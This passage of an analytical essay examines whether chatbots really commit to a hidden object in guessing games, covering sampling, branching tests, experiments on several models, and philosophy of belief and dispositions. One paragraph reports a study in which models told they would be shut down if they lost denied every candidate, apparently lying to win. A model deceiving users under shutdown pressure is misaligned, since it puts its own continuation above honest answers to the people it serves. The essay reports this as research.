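*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) identifies the same tendency in the Gumbel-max method, where reusing the noise behind an observed token always raises that token's probability in the altered text. In the example, once the chatbot has said "yes" to "Is it alive?", reusing the draw raises the probability of "yes" to "Is it metal?" from 50% to 100%. For the program that draws an object first, that probability falls to zero.

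*Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) shows this effect in an experiment where real models answered whole sets of multiple-choice questions many times. When every answer had its own seed, Ali found no sign in any of twelve runs that questions tended to be right or wrong together. When all the questions in a round shared a seed, some groups of questions did tend to be right or wrong together. A random number that favoured the letter B at a certain position favoured it in every question whose answer appeared at that position, whatever the question was about. With Qwen2.5-7B, the letter of the correct option explained 73% of the variation in how strongly a question belonged to the largest such group.

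If the software restarts from the same seed for every reply, a game could show a similar pattern. If the first draw is 0.05 and "yes" comes first in the list, the chatbot will say "yes" whenever the network gives that answer a probability of at least 5%, which is nearly the rule the cat-and-coin program follows.

Later researchers have used shared noise in ways that don't depend on any claim about commitments. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) gives two models the same noise to compare them. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) recovers the noise behind a piece of student writing and reuses it with a changed prompt, with a setting that controls how closely the new text should resemble the old one. This setting would be unnecessary if the noise already contained the content of the text.

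### What a defender can still say

A weaker version of the objection is true. After the last yes-or-no question has been answered, a deterministic chatbot has only one possible reply to "What was the object?", so its answer is fixed before the user asks for it. But the same is true of every deterministic program, including one that doesn't choose an object until it receives the request. The reply is also fixed only for that exact wording. If the user wrote "I give up, tell me" instead, a chatbot that hadn't committed to an object might name a different one, while a player with an otter in mind would still say "otter".

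A better reply is that determinism can complete a commitment, even though it doesn't amount to one. Suppose a network strongly favours the answers that fit an otter, whatever the user asks and in whatever order, and gives each of them a probability of 99%. If the software samples, there is about an 18% chance that at least one of twenty answers won't fit. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable answer, so all twenty will fit, and the strong tendency becomes an exact rule. On this account, Shanahan and colleagues were mistaken to treat variation under sampling as decisive, since a little randomness could hide a very stable policy.

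Determinism can't show that such a network exists, so this reply needs other evidence. The second commenter in the 2023 discussion doubted that training would produce one. The text after "Ready" would have to vary greatly with instructions about what it should contain but not at all with questions, which seemed to the commenter too delicate a balance for any training method to aim at. That was a guess, and a network that strongly favoured one item might manage it more easily than the commenter supposed. But the measurements by Luo and colleagues support the commenter's doubt for at least one model, since the item that GPT-4o named at temperature zero changed during every game.

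## Choosing a test that can detect a commitment

A useful test has to give different results for a chatbot that has settled on an object and one that hasn't. Reading the conversation can't tell them apart, because a player that makes up its answers as it goes can produce the same conversations, in the same proportions, as one that picks an object before the game begins.

### Choosing early and choosing late

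Suppose the object must be an otter, a beaver, a duck or a goose, all equally likely. An early player draws one of them before the first question and answers truthfully about it. A late player starts without an object. For each question, it works out how probable "yes" is given the answers so far, and says "yes" with that probability. When the user gives up, it draws one of the objects that fit all its answers.

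The user asks whether the object has fur and then gives up. The early player says "yes" and then "otter" whenever it drew the otter at the start, which happens in a quarter of games. The late player says "yes" half the time, because two of the four animals have fur, and then picks the otter over the beaver half the time, so it also gives this ending in a quarter of games. For both players, each of the other three endings also occurs in a quarter of games.

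This holds for any number of objects and questions. Let x be the object named at the end and a₁ … aₙ the answers. The late player produces that game with probability

P(a₁) × P(a₂ | a₁) × … × P(aₙ | a₁ … aₙ₋₁) × P(x | a₁ … aₙ)

By the chain rule of probability, this product equals P(a₁ … aₙ, x), the probability of those answers and that object together. The early player produces the same game with probability

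P(x) × P(a₁ … aₙ | x)

where the second factor is 1 if all the answers are true of x and 0 if any is false. This also equals P(a₁ … aₙ, x). The user may choose each question in the light of earlier answers, because both players give those answers with the same probabilities. The two sets of transcripts therefore have identical distributions, and collecting more of them won't help.

Cryptographers use this equivalence and call the late procedure lazy sampling. Their security proofs often imagine a function that assigns an independent random output to every possible input. Nobody could write out the whole table, since 256-bit inputs would need 2²⁵⁶ entries. The program in the proof instead draws an output the first time it receives an input, and records it so that it can return the same output if that input is repeated. An attacker who can only send inputs and read outputs can't tell this program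 from one with a complete table. In twenty questions, the transcript serves as the record.

### Why a language model might choose late

A network's initial training rewards it for predicting text that people wrote. In a written record of twenty questions between two people, the answerer has usually chosen an object before the first question, but the text doesn't reveal it until the end. So the best prediction of the next answer is the late player's probability. If the text so far fits two furry animals and two birds equally well, a good predictor gives "yes" to the fur question a probability of 50%, even though the answerer already knows the answer.

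In an online discussion of such predictions, one commenter gave the example of a model that can't predict which of two people wrote an unsigned comment. The writer knows who wrote it, so the uncertainty is only in the prediction. By the same reasoning, widely spread probabilities in a network don't show that the player it is predicting hasn't chosen yet.

With a chatbot, though, there is no such person. The software draws "yes" from the network's prediction and adds it to the conversation, and the network then predicts the next words as if "yes" were a fact about somebody's object. If the predictions were perfect and the software sampled from them, the chatbot would be exactly the late player, and its games would be indistinguishable from those of people who had chosen first. Natural-looking play is therefore weak evidence of a choice. Real chatbots may be far from this ideal, especially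 after fine-tuning, which can push most of the probability onto the top answer.

### What changes when the user can go back

Returning to an earlier point in the game distinguishes players that look the same in a transcript. The table adds a third player, which, like the late player, chooses nothing at the start. It computes the same probabilities as the late player but always gives the most likely answer, choosing "yes" over "no" and the otter over the beaver when there is a tie.

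| Player | Regenerating the final reply, after "yes" to fur | Branching before the first question, with "Is it an otter?", "Is it a beaver?" and so on in four separate copies |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Same object with probability 1 | Exactly one "yes" |
| Late | Same object with probability 1/2 | Exactly one "yes" in 42% of attempts |
| Greedy, with no choice | Same object with probability 1 | "No" to all four |

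Regeneration distinguishes the early player from the late one, because the late player draws again between the otter and the beaver. The greedy player always gives the same final reply, for the same reason as the cat-and-coin program, so regeneration can't distinguish it from the early player.

Branching shows that the greedy player hasn't committed to an animal. Before the first question, each animal has a probability of 25%, so "no" is the most likely answer to each of the four questions. The greedy player therefore answers "no" in every branch, and no animal on the list fits all four answers.

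The late player may pass by luck. It has a 1/4 chance of saying "yes" in each copy, independently of the other copies, so the chance of exactly one "yes" is 4 × 1/4 × (3/4)³, or about 42%. If the user repeats all four questions, an early player must also give its single "yes" to the same animal again. The late player has about a 4.4% chance of giving a single "yes" to the same animal in two sets of questions, and about a 0.5% chance of doing so in three.

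Each copy of the conversation has to start after the chatbot says that it has chosen an object. If the user goes back to a point before the instruction to think of one, even a chatbot that honestly chooses at the start may choose a different object the next time. The copies also have to preserve anything in which the chatbot might have recorded its choice.

Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026) built a working version of this test in *Lying to Win*. They gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B a list of three to five objects, told them to choose one secretly, and asked several questions about the object's properties. They then copied the conversation once for each remaining candidate and asked in each copy whether that candidate was the chosen object. They set the temperature to zero and repeated each game with the list in every possible order. In the basic game, none of the models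 ever denied all the candidates. When they told the model it would be shut down if it lost, Qwen denied them all in 42% of games and Gemini in about 27%, while GPT-4o never did.

Marioriyad and colleagues' results don't show whether a chatbot can keep an unwritten choice, because their instructions required the model to write its selected object in every reply. They were looking for deception, and a model that denies an object it has just written down is at least contradicting the record. Without that record, a model that denies every candidate could be a greedy player with no choice to conceal. Their scoring also counts only games in which every answer is "no", but a test for commitment has to count two "yes" answers as a failure too.

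Baldelli and colleagues used forked games of hangman to look for a hidden word.

### Adding up the "yes" answers

A related test adds up probabilities. Suppose a player has chosen a whole number from 1 to 10 and someone asks, "Is it 7?" An honest player says "yes" exactly when the number is 7, so the probability of "yes" is the probability that the player chose 7. The same goes for the other nine numbers. Because the player must have chosen one of the ten, the ten "yes" probabilities must add up to 1.

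In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) applied this rule to 17 models. Each trial consisted of an instruction to think of a number, a reply confirming that the model had done so, and a question about one number. They ran 200 trials for each number, normally at a temperature of 1.

Seven models, including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and three versions of GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini, had a sum of 0 because they said "no" to every number in every trial. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models were judging how likely a guess was to be right, and a guess from ten numbers is usually wrong. But a model that did this correctly and sampled its answer would say "yes" about 20 times in 200. These models therefore behaved neither like players with a number in mind nor like late players. Fine-tuning may have reduced their chance of saying "yes"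 from 10% to almost nothing.

The August 2024 version of GPT-4o did much better, with a sum of 1.085 at the usual temperature. At a temperature of 0.1, it said "yes" to 7 in 89.5% of trials, to 6 in 8.5% and to 8 in 0.5%, for a sum of 0.985. With 200 trials per number, chance alone could easily explain both differences from 1.

A sum of 1 doesn't prove an early choice, because the late player also passes. It says "yes" to each number with a probability of 10%, and ten times 10% is 1. A model that said "yes" to a tenth of all questions, regardless of topic, would pass too. The sum uses averages over many games, so it can't show whether the answers within one game agree with each other, as a commitment requires.

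The separate figures are more informative than their total. Every trial began with the same text, so if the model had no other place to keep a number, the ten questions were effectively branches from one starting point. A model already committed to a number there would say "yes" to that number every time and never to the others. At a temperature of 1, GPT-4o said "yes" to 7 in 60.5% of trials, to 6 in 20% and to 8 in 12.5%. These figures resemble those of a late player with a strong preference for 7. At 0.1, the model comes much closer to a commitment to 7, but it may just tend to say "yes" when someone mentions 7. To find out whether it treats 7 as its number, we would still have to ask whether the number is odd, or greater than 5.

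Changing the size of the range suggests that the good result at ten was partly luck. These are the sums for the same version of GPT-4o:

| Highest number allowed | Sum of "yes" probabilities |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.18 |
| 5 | 1.6 |
| 7 | 0.92 |
| 9 | 2.025 |
| 10 | 1.085 |
| 20 | 0.08 |
| 30 | 0 |
| 40 | 0.005 |

When the model had three numbers to choose from, it said "yes" to more than two of them on average, and when it had only two, it said "no" to both. A player with a number in mind would have a sum of 1 in every row, and so would a competent late player.

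The sum also changed with the temperature, reaching 1.245 at 0.7, which is too far above 1 to be chance. We should expect this if each answer is determined separately. Lowering the temperature makes a likely "yes" more likely and an unlikely one less likely, and the total need not stay at 1.

### Consistent answers and contradictions

Waiting for the chatbot to contradict itself during twenty questions is a simpler test, but neither outcome settles whether it had chosen an object at the start. It could answer consistently either way. If no object fits all its answers, it can't have been describing one accurately, but it may have chosen one and made an ordinary mistake.

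*Multi-Turn Puzzles* (Badola, Simon and colleagues, 2025) includes such a test in a set of conversational games for language models. The model chooses a secret word from a list of 80 to 100 nouns, each listed with its categories, such as "mammal". A program then asks up to 20 yes-or-no questions about those categories and tracks which words still fit. Some questions are traps, such as asking about a category the model has already ruled out or one that all the remaining words share. The model loses only if it contradicts an earlier answer.

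Badola and colleagues present the game as a measure of consistency. Gemini 2.0 Pro finished 95.5% of its games without a contradiction, the cheaper Gemini 2.0 Flash 91.2%, and the cheapest version, Flash-Lite, 82.5%. These scores are good evidence that the larger models could keep track of what they had said, but no evidence that they had chosen a word, since a player that chose its word late would score 100% if it read the transcript correctly.

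Huang and colleagues set a much longer test. They told GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to think of an object and asked up to 250 questions that compared it with other objects, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant or shorter than a pencil. GPT-4o mini contradicted itself in all 200 games, after about 41 questions on average. GPT-4o reached the end without a contradiction in 13.5% of its games.

They attribute these failures mainly to the lack of a stable hidden object, but one of their control experiments makes that doubtful. When they told GPT-4o the object at every step, it still finished only 21% of games without a contradiction. When they also gave it the correct rankings of objects by size, weight and so on, that figure rose to only 27.5%.

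Adding the object to the rankings helped GPT-4o considerably, since it finished only 3% of games with the rankings alone. But a player that has an object in mind and answers each question correctly 99% of the time would still get through 250 questions without an error in only about 8% of games, compared with 82% for 20 questions. A long game therefore demands so much accuracy that it is a poor test of commitment, unless the same model does well when it is given the object.

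In a third experiment, Huang and colleagues used a magic trick. They told each model to think of four numbers, then follow instructions to rearrange and discard them in its head. If the model followed the instructions correctly, the last number left would equal one it had set aside earlier. Among the models that answered directly, Llama 3.1 405B did best, naming two equal numbers in 26% of trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before replying, succeeded in all 150.

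Failure here is again hard to interpret, because the steps are difficult. Success is also hard to interpret, because a model that has chosen nothing can invent four numbers after the final question, work through the steps and report the result. It could even recognise the trick and name any number twice. Huang and colleagues attribute DeepSeek-R1's success to its written reasoning rather than to hidden numbers it had kept in mind.

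### Asking for the object during the game

Since answers to ordinary questions reveal so little, another option is to ask for the object directly but keep the question out of the original conversation. Luo and colleagues did this by asking a side question in a copy of the conversation after each turn. They numbered the ten candidates from 0 to 9 and asked for the number of the selected one. They set the temperature to zero, except on some reasoning models that didn't allow it.

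GPT-4o changed the target it named at 43.36% of turns when the candidates were numbers and at 22.64% when they were entities. Among models without reasoning, ByteDance's Seed-1.6 changed its target least often, at about 17% of turns with numbers and 11% with entities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its target at every turn with numbers but at only about 12% of turns with entities. The format may partly explain this large gap, because in the number game the model has to give a number's position in a list, and the position is itself a number.

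Luo and colleagues treat the replies as measurements of the model's internal belief, and changes in the replies as changes in that belief. Shkolnikov objects that the side question may create the answer it seems to measure. The question adds new text to the context and assumes the model has already selected something, so a model that has selected nothing will still have to name something. If it names 3 after one turn and 7 after the next, that doesn't show it abandoned 3, because it may never have chosen 3.

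To test this, Shkolnikov repeated the procedure on two models with public weights, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. In one version, he told the model to choose one of ten options secretly and reply "DONE". In another, the instructions also stated that the secret choice was option 8. His software supplied the answers to the yes-or-no questions, so the model's answers couldn't affect the outcome. He then read the probabilities of the ten possible replies directly, which avoided any effect of sampling.

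Without a stated choice, the replies were spread over the ten options and changed from turn to turn, much as Luo and colleagues found. With a stated choice, the model gave option 8 about 99.9% of the probability, and the changes almost disappeared. Shkolnikov also had the software draw a choice at random from the model's probabilities and add it to the conversation. The model's later preference followed that choice in about 99% of branches. These results come from a single-author preprint, and the main comparison uses one list of options and one target, but the difference is very large.

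Shkolnikov is right that a reply to the side question can't show what the model had chosen beforehand, or that it had chosen anything. But his results make the side question a more useful test for the absence of a choice. The same models reliably report a choice when it is in the conversation, so their changing replies when it isn't are unlikely to come from trouble with the question. A target that keeps changing is therefore good evidence against a commitment that the model can report. A steady target is much weaker evidence for a commitment, since a model that named 7 whenever anyone asked would also produce one.

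A training experiment by Luo and colleagues shows that a model can learn to give steadier answers to the side question "Which one did you select?" without making its other answers fit that selection. They started with Qwen 2.5 14B, whose target changed at about 37% of turns and which contradicted itself in every number game. They trained one version to keep its side replies close to its first. Its target then changed at only 14% of turns, but it still contradicted itself in every game. They trained another version to reproduce replies from games without contradictions. It contradicted itself in only 14% of games, although its target still changed at about 32% of turns. Judged by the side question alone, the first version would seem to have made progress towards a commitment.

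### How old the tested models are

Most of this evidence comes from models that are now at least a year old. Luo and colleagues published in 2026 but used GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Seed-1.6 and DeepSeek-v3.1. The study by Huang and colleagues first appeared in 2025, and its newest models date from April of that year. The newest model Badola and colleagues tested was an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from March 2025. Of the experiments described here, only Shkolnikov's, from September 2026, used models released that year, and neither model is a leading commercial system.

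Nobody seems to have published a branching test on the leading commercial models of mid to late 2026, so the percentages above may be badly out of date for them. More capable models probably contradict themselves less often, but that would make their answers harder to interpret, because a very accurate player that chooses late never contradicts itself. The equivalence between early and late choice doesn't depend on a model's ability, so testers will still need to return to an earlier point in the game and ask a different question.

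### A procedure

The following procedure is for a chatbot with a list of ten candidates. On a shared server, it is better to spread the repetitions over different times of day.

1. **Run a control.** State the object in the instructions and play several games. If the chatbot often answers wrongly even then, its mistakes in the real test won't reveal much about commitment.
2. **Save the starting point.** Tell the chatbot to choose secretly, wait for it to confirm, and keep a copy of the conversation and of any hidden notes that later replies can use.
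3. **Ask about every candidate.** From the saved point, ask "Is it X?" in a separate copy for each of the ten candidates, and repeat the whole set 20 times. This takes 200 short requests.
4. **Change the questions and their order.** If one candidate always gets the "yes", play at least 20 games from the saved point with different questions in different orders, and ask for the object at the end of each.
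5. **Regenerate the final reply.** If the chatbot samples, take one finished game and request the object 60 times. With greedy decoding or a fixed seed, skip this step, because the result is known in advance.

| Result | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Step 3: "no" to every candidate | A commitment to any object on the list at the saved point, if the chatbot answers honestly | A choice made later in the game |
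| Step 3: "yes" to several candidates, or to different ones on different repetitions | A firm commitment at the saved point | A strong preference that sampling sometimes overrides |
| Step 4: different objects after different questions | A firm commitment at the saved point | A choice that became fixed partway through |
| Step 5: many different objects | A choice settled by the end of that game | Nothing about games with other questions |
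| Step 5: the same object 60 times | A chance of more than about 5% of naming another object, with 95% confidence | A choice made only during the game |
| Steps 3 and 4: one object throughout, and every answer true of it | A late player with several live candidates, and a greedy player whose object depends on the questions | Failures on questions that nobody asked, and whether the object is recorded anywhere |

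If a chatbot fails at the saved point, the tester can save the conversation after five questions and after ten, and repeat steps 3 and 4 from each save. The earliest point from which every branch leads to the same object is the best estimate of when the answer became fixed. In the four-animal example, the late player reaches that point only when one animal is left or when the player names one.

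## When a disposition amounts to a commitment

A chatbot could pass every step of that procedure even if nobody could find its object in the conversation, in a hidden note or anywhere else. According to the objection from dispositions, it would still be committed to the object, because people believe and intend many things they aren't thinking about at the time.

### Beliefs that nobody is thinking about

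Someone who plans to see a dentist on Friday still has that plan while asleep on Wednesday. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of Harry, who believes that plaid ties are hideous even though the thought rarely crosses his mind. Philosophers call the passing thought an occurrent belief and the lasting state a dispositional or standing belief. Similarly, a player who has picked an otter in twenty questions keeps that choice while working out whether the last answer was right.

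These examples don't yet support the objection. On a common view of memory, Harry's head contains a record of his opinion, which he retrieves when he sees a tie. His belief is inactive but stored, like the word "otter" in a chatbot's hidden note.

People also believe things for which they have no separate record. Anyone who knows that there are eight planets believes that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on for every larger number. The brain is unlikely to store each of these beliefs, but they all follow quickly from one that it does store, so they still depend on a record.

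The objection needs a case with no relevant record, and philosophers have discussed one since the 1970s. A chess computer runs on many specific strategies, which together mean that it nearly always tries to get its queen out early. No line of the program gives that instruction or quickly implies it. Most philosophers wouldn't say the computer believes it should do this, but a person's behaviour could have the same kind of origin. A chatbot's training might similarly leave it with thousands of small tendencies that together make every answer fit an otter.

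### Belief as a pattern of behaviour

A disposition is a tendency to do something in certain circumstances. A glass can be fragile even if nobody ever strikes it. On the simple conditional analysis, a thing is disposed to do M in circumstances C if and only if it would do M if C occurred. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) lists Gilbert Ryle (1949) among the philosophers who endorsed this analysis. A dispositional commitment in twenty questions fits the analysis because it consists of what the chatbot would say in response to each series of questions.

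Dispositionalists explain belief in terms of dispositions to act. For Ruth Barcan Marcus (1990), people believe something if, given their desires, needs and circumstances, they are disposed to act as if it were so. Robert Stalnaker (1984) defined belief and desire in terms of each other. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if it and one's other beliefs were true. To desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true.

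An imaginary alien called Rudolfo shows why this view is attractive. He becomes a tax lawyer and a football fan, and behaves in every way like his neighbours. It seems natural to say that he believes a field goal is worth three points, even though we know nothing about what is inside his head.

Stalnaker needed both definitions because a belief doesn't produce any particular behaviour without a desire. Someone who believes it will rain takes an umbrella only if they want to stay dry. Similarly, in twenty questions, an honest player whose number is 3 and a liar whose number is 7 could give the same answers, if the liar has decided to answer as if the number were 3. So an answer policy can identify a player's object only if we assume the player is trying to answer truthfully.

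Eric Schwitzgebel broadened the view to include dispositions to think and feel as well as to act. On his account, someone who believes there is beer in the fridge is disposed to feel surprised if they find none, and a being with only some of the usual dispositions is a borderline case of believing. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, argue that his changes do not rescue dispositionalism.

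In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) apply these theories to language agents, programs that combine a language model with files for memories and plans. One agent in a simulated town had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident, asked what activities they would like and changed its plans to suit them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that the theories of Marcus and Stalnaker imply that such agents have beliefs and desires. On Schwitzgebel's theory, agents that lack conscious experience could still be borderline believers.

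This only partly supports the objection. Those theories require no particular internal structure, so they allow for beliefs that aren't written down. But the agents in the example have their beliefs written down, as English sentences in a memory file that the software feeds to the model. The example therefore doesn't show that a chatbot without such a file has the dispositions the theories require.

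### Belief as an inner state that does the work

Most contemporary philosophers of mind accept at least the main ideas of representationalism. On this view, a person who believes something normally has an inner state that represents it and helps to produce what the person thinks and does. A sentence in the brain that never affected reasoning or action wouldn't be a belief. A belief in this sense is much like a stored commitment, which also requires later answers to use the record.

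In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose a representationalist standard with four criteria for counting a language model's internal representation as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. "Use" means that the model draws on the representation to produce its output. Each criterion can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

Herrmann and Levinstein look inside the model for largely practical reasons. To find out whether a person thinks rain is likelier than snow, a researcher can offer a choice between a dollar if it rains and a dollar if it snows. A language model can't receive the dollar, and it isn't clear that it would care about money if it could. But researchers can read and alter every number in the network, which they can't do with a brain. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that many theories of belief don't require an internal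 representation of truth.

Representationalists and dispositionalists would therefore disagree about a chatbot whose answers all fit an otter although no part of it represents one. The chess example creates some difficulty for representationalists. If they count every belief-like pattern of behaviour as a belief, whatever produces it, their view may end up no different from dispositionalism. If they don't, they may have to deny that people have some of the beliefs they seem to have.

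If the chatbot would have named the otter whatever the user asked, its answer was fixed, whether or not it believed anything. We can therefore judge whether the answer was fixed without deciding which theory of belief is correct. But the disposition required is very demanding, because it has to hold for every series of questions the user could have asked.

### What the disposition must be like

Suppose the chatbot has to think of a whole number from 1 to 10. Its disposition amounts to a commitment if it meets four conditions from the moment it says that it has chosen:

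1. **Coverage.** It has an answer to every question the user could ask about the number, including questions that nobody will ask. "I don't know" is acceptable if the chatbot lacks the relevant knowledge.
2. **Joint fit.** One number makes all of these answers true.
3. **Order-independence.** The answers and the number finally named don't depend on the order of the questions.
4. **Stability under rewording.** Changes that leave the meaning of a question alone also leave the answer alone.

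A disposition amounts to a commitment only if the answers it would produce in all possible games fit the same object. The cat-and-coin program fails this test because, although its answers fit one object within each game, that object depends on which question comes first.

If every question has a definite answer, coverage and joint fit together guarantee the other two conditions, order-independence and rewording. An answer that is true of 7 stays true whatever the order or wording of the questions. Those two conditions are still worth testing separately, because failures of joint fit often show up when the order or wording changes. The tests also need some leeway for vague questions. A player with an otter in mind might reasonably call it large after a question about mice and small after a question about whales.

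Rewording tests for a commitment only if it comes after the chatbot is supposed to have chosen. A person asked to "pick a number" on Monday and "choose a number" on Tuesday may settle on two different numbers, which doesn't show that either choice was unreal. But if, after supposedly choosing, the chatbot answers as if the number were 7 when questioned in English and 4 when questioned in French, it hasn't settled on a single number.

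We can count the answers that joint fit requires. A yes-or-no question about the number divides the ten candidates into those for which the true answer is "yes" and those for which it is "no". For example, "Is it odd?" puts 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 in the "yes" group. Each number can go in either group, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible divisions and therefore 1,024 questions that differ in more than wording. A player whose number is 7 has to answer "yes" to the 512 questions whose "yes" group contains 7 and "no" to the other 512.

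There are 2¹⁰²⁴ ways to answer all 1,024 questions, a figure with 309 digits. Only ten of them fit a number from 1 to 10. A chatbot is therefore extremely unlikely to be disposed to answer in one of those ten ways by chance. If it were, without having stored a number, we would want to know what in its training had produced that disposition.

### Two chatbots that never vary

Two imaginary chatbots show how the conditions work. One always answers as if the number were 7, although it has no record of a number. The other says "no" to whichever number the user suggests and names 4 when the user gives up.

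| Condition | Answers as if the number were 7 | Denies every number, then names 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Met | Met |
| Joint fit | Met, because every answer is true of 7 | Not met, because it has denied all ten numbers, including 4 |
| Order-independence | Met | Met |
| Stability under rewording | Met: "Is it odd?" and "Does halving it leave a remainder?" both get "yes" | Met: "Is it 4?" and "Did you pick four?" both get "no" |

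The chatbot that denies every number is perfectly stable, so stability isn't enough for a commitment. Several of the models Huang and colleagues tested behaved much like this chatbot.

If the user had said "think of any whole number", with no upper limit, no series of denials, however long, would expose the problem. A user who had tried every number up to a million could still think the chatbot had picked a larger one. Infinitely many whole numbers fit any finite list of denials, even though none fits the entire policy. Whether a single number fits all the answers the chatbot would give therefore depends on the whole policy, and the answers in any one game may not reveal it.

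The chatbot that answers as if the number were 7 meets all four conditions, but only because the example stipulates that it does. It would also answer this way in every game, and was disposed to do so before the user asked it to think of a number, so it is hard to say that it chose 7 when it received the instruction. A person who always picks 7 at least does something each time, even if they only remember a favourite number. The chatbot's disposition fixed its answer in advance, but the chatbot doesn't seem to have carried out the user's instruction.

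### Kripke's objection

In 1982, Saul Kripke, drawing on the work of Ludwig Wittgenstein, raised a well-known problem for dispositional accounts of meaning. Handfield and Bird, in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, explain it with two people called Don and Van. By "plus", Don means ordinary addition. Van means a different operation, "quus":

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise

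If neither Don nor Van has ever encountered a number as large as 57, they have given the same answers so far. But if asked for 68 plus 57, Don would say 125 and Van would say 5. One might say that they mean different things because they are disposed to answer differently.

Kripke had three objections to this suggestion. Human dispositions are finite, whereas addition applies to numbers too large for anyone to read in a lifetime. People are also disposed to make mistakes. Someone who answers 456 when asked for 189 plus 277 has added wrongly, since the sum is 466. But if meaning is just a disposition, that person meant another operation for which 456 is correct. Finally, a disposition determines only what someone will answer, not what they ought to answer according to a rule.

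The same objections apply to twenty questions. Suppose a player has chosen an elephant, correctly says that it is a mammal, and then carelessly says that it lays eggs. The second answer is a mistake because of what the player chose, even if nobody notices. Now suppose a chatbot with no stored object is disposed to give the same two answers. Those answers fit a platypus, but if the chatbot would also say that the animal has a trunk, the three answers together fit no animal. Nothing in the answers themselves makes "it lays eggs" the mistake, even though it would be natural to say that the chatbot had an elephant in mind and was wrong about the eggs.

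The joint-fit condition makes this problem worse. Under this condition, a single wrong answer proves that there was no dispositional commitment, so a chatbot could never have such a commitment and make a mistake about its object. Real players make mistakes, so a definition this strict is of limited use for them.

But the objection is weaker here than it is for meaning. Finitude matters little with ten candidate numbers, because only 1,024 yes-or-no questions differ in substance. The rules of the game also supply part of the missing "ought", since they require true answers about one object, and the disposition only has to determine which object that is.

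A chatbot's dispositions to answer questions can single out one number from a short list even if some of the answers are wrong for that number. Any two numbers from 1 to 10 call for different answers to exactly half of the 1,024 possible yes-or-no questions about which number it is. If a chatbot answers 255 of them wrongly for 7 and the rest correctly, it must answer at least 257 wrongly for any other number, so 7 is still the best fit. We can then say that the chatbot is committed to 7 and call the 255 wrong answers errors. This method gives obscure questions, such as whether the number is 2, 3 or 8, the same weight as obvious ones. It also requires a list of candidates. In an open game about animals, someone has to decide which animals to include and how much weight to give each answer.

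### Answers under better conditions

Dispositionalists often reply to Kripke that what matters is how someone would answer under ideal conditions. A tired person may say 456 but would say 466 when rested and given enough time.

It is hard to describe ideal conditions without assuming what they are supposed to show. If "ideal" means "such that the player answers correctly about an elephant", we must already know that the object is an elephant. With a chatbot, a tester can avoid this problem by specifying greedy decoding, short questions, a short conversation and no competing requests on the server, without mentioning any animal. If the chatbot's answers fit an elephant under those conditions, the tester has a reason to treat the remark about eggs in a longer game as an error.

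Some philosophers develop this reply by pointing out that a disposition can exist without producing its usual effect. A fragile glass wrapped in packing material won't break when struck, but it is still fragile. Philosophers call the packing a mask or an antidote. A chatbot's disposition could be masked too. If the service blocks every answer that contains the word "otter", the network may still be disposed to name an otter, although no user will ever see it do so.

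A fink changes the disposition itself at the moment of the test. C. B. Martin imagined a dead wire attached to a device that senses when a conductor is about to touch the wire and instantly makes it live. The wire would conduct electricity if anyone touched it, so the simple conditional analysis wrongly implies that it is live all along.

A chatbot could be finkish in the same way. Suppose its software does nothing when the user says "think of a number", but writes a number in a hidden note as soon as the first question arrives. It takes the number from the date, so on the 7th of the month it writes 7. Every branch that day leads to 7, whatever the question, so the chatbot passes the branching test from the saved point. Yet there was no note before the first question, and the network had no tendency towards 7. Shkolnikov has a similar worry, that a side question may create the selection it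 seems to measure.

David Lewis revised the simple analysis to give the right result for the wire. On his version, a thing is disposed to do M in circumstances C if it has an intrinsic property that, together with C, would cause it to do M if C came about and the thing kept the property for long enough. The dead wire has no such property, because the device has to supply it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this version doesn't obviously deal with masks. Some philosophers instead defend the simple analysis by arguing that the packed glass isn't disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without its packing.

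If Lewis is right about finks, a chatbot with a dispositional commitment must contain something that causes its answers to fit one object. This brings the two theories of belief closer together, but they still differ. The molecular structure of a glass causes it to break when struck, but nobody would say that the structure represents breaking. A network's weights could likewise cause every answer to fit an otter without any part of it representing an otter.

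### Which system has the disposition

C. B. Martin and John Heil used finks and masks to answer Kripke. On their account, a person who adds wrongly still has the disposition to add correctly, but something interferes with it. This is plausible when a loud noise makes someone forget to carry a digit. Handfield and Bird object that people also make mistakes in a silent room with plenty of coffee and paper, because their concentration or memory fails. The interference then comes from the person who is supposed to have the disposition.

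They argue that a thing can't have a disposition if its own make-up reliably prevents that disposition from showing. Their example is a pile of uranium that would melt down on its own, next to a safety mechanism that drops boron rods into the pile when radiation rises. The uranium is disposed to melt down, but the uranium, rods and mechanism taken together are not. But Michael Fara holds that some objects do have a disposition along with a built-in feature that stops it from showing, so the argument is not settled.

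Whichever side is right, it helps to specify which system is supposed to have the disposition. In the example of the number taken from the date, the network alone had no disposition towards 7 before the first question, but the whole service did, if that includes the software and the clock. A user plays against the whole service, so for the user the answer was fixed that day.

Sampling raises the same issue for the network that gives a 99% probability to each answer that fits an otter. The random draw interferes from outside with the network's very consistent tendency, but it is part of how the chatbot works. The chatbot is therefore disposed only to give answers that usually fit an otter. People who disagree about whether such a chatbot is committed may be talking about different systems.

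### Correcting a mistake

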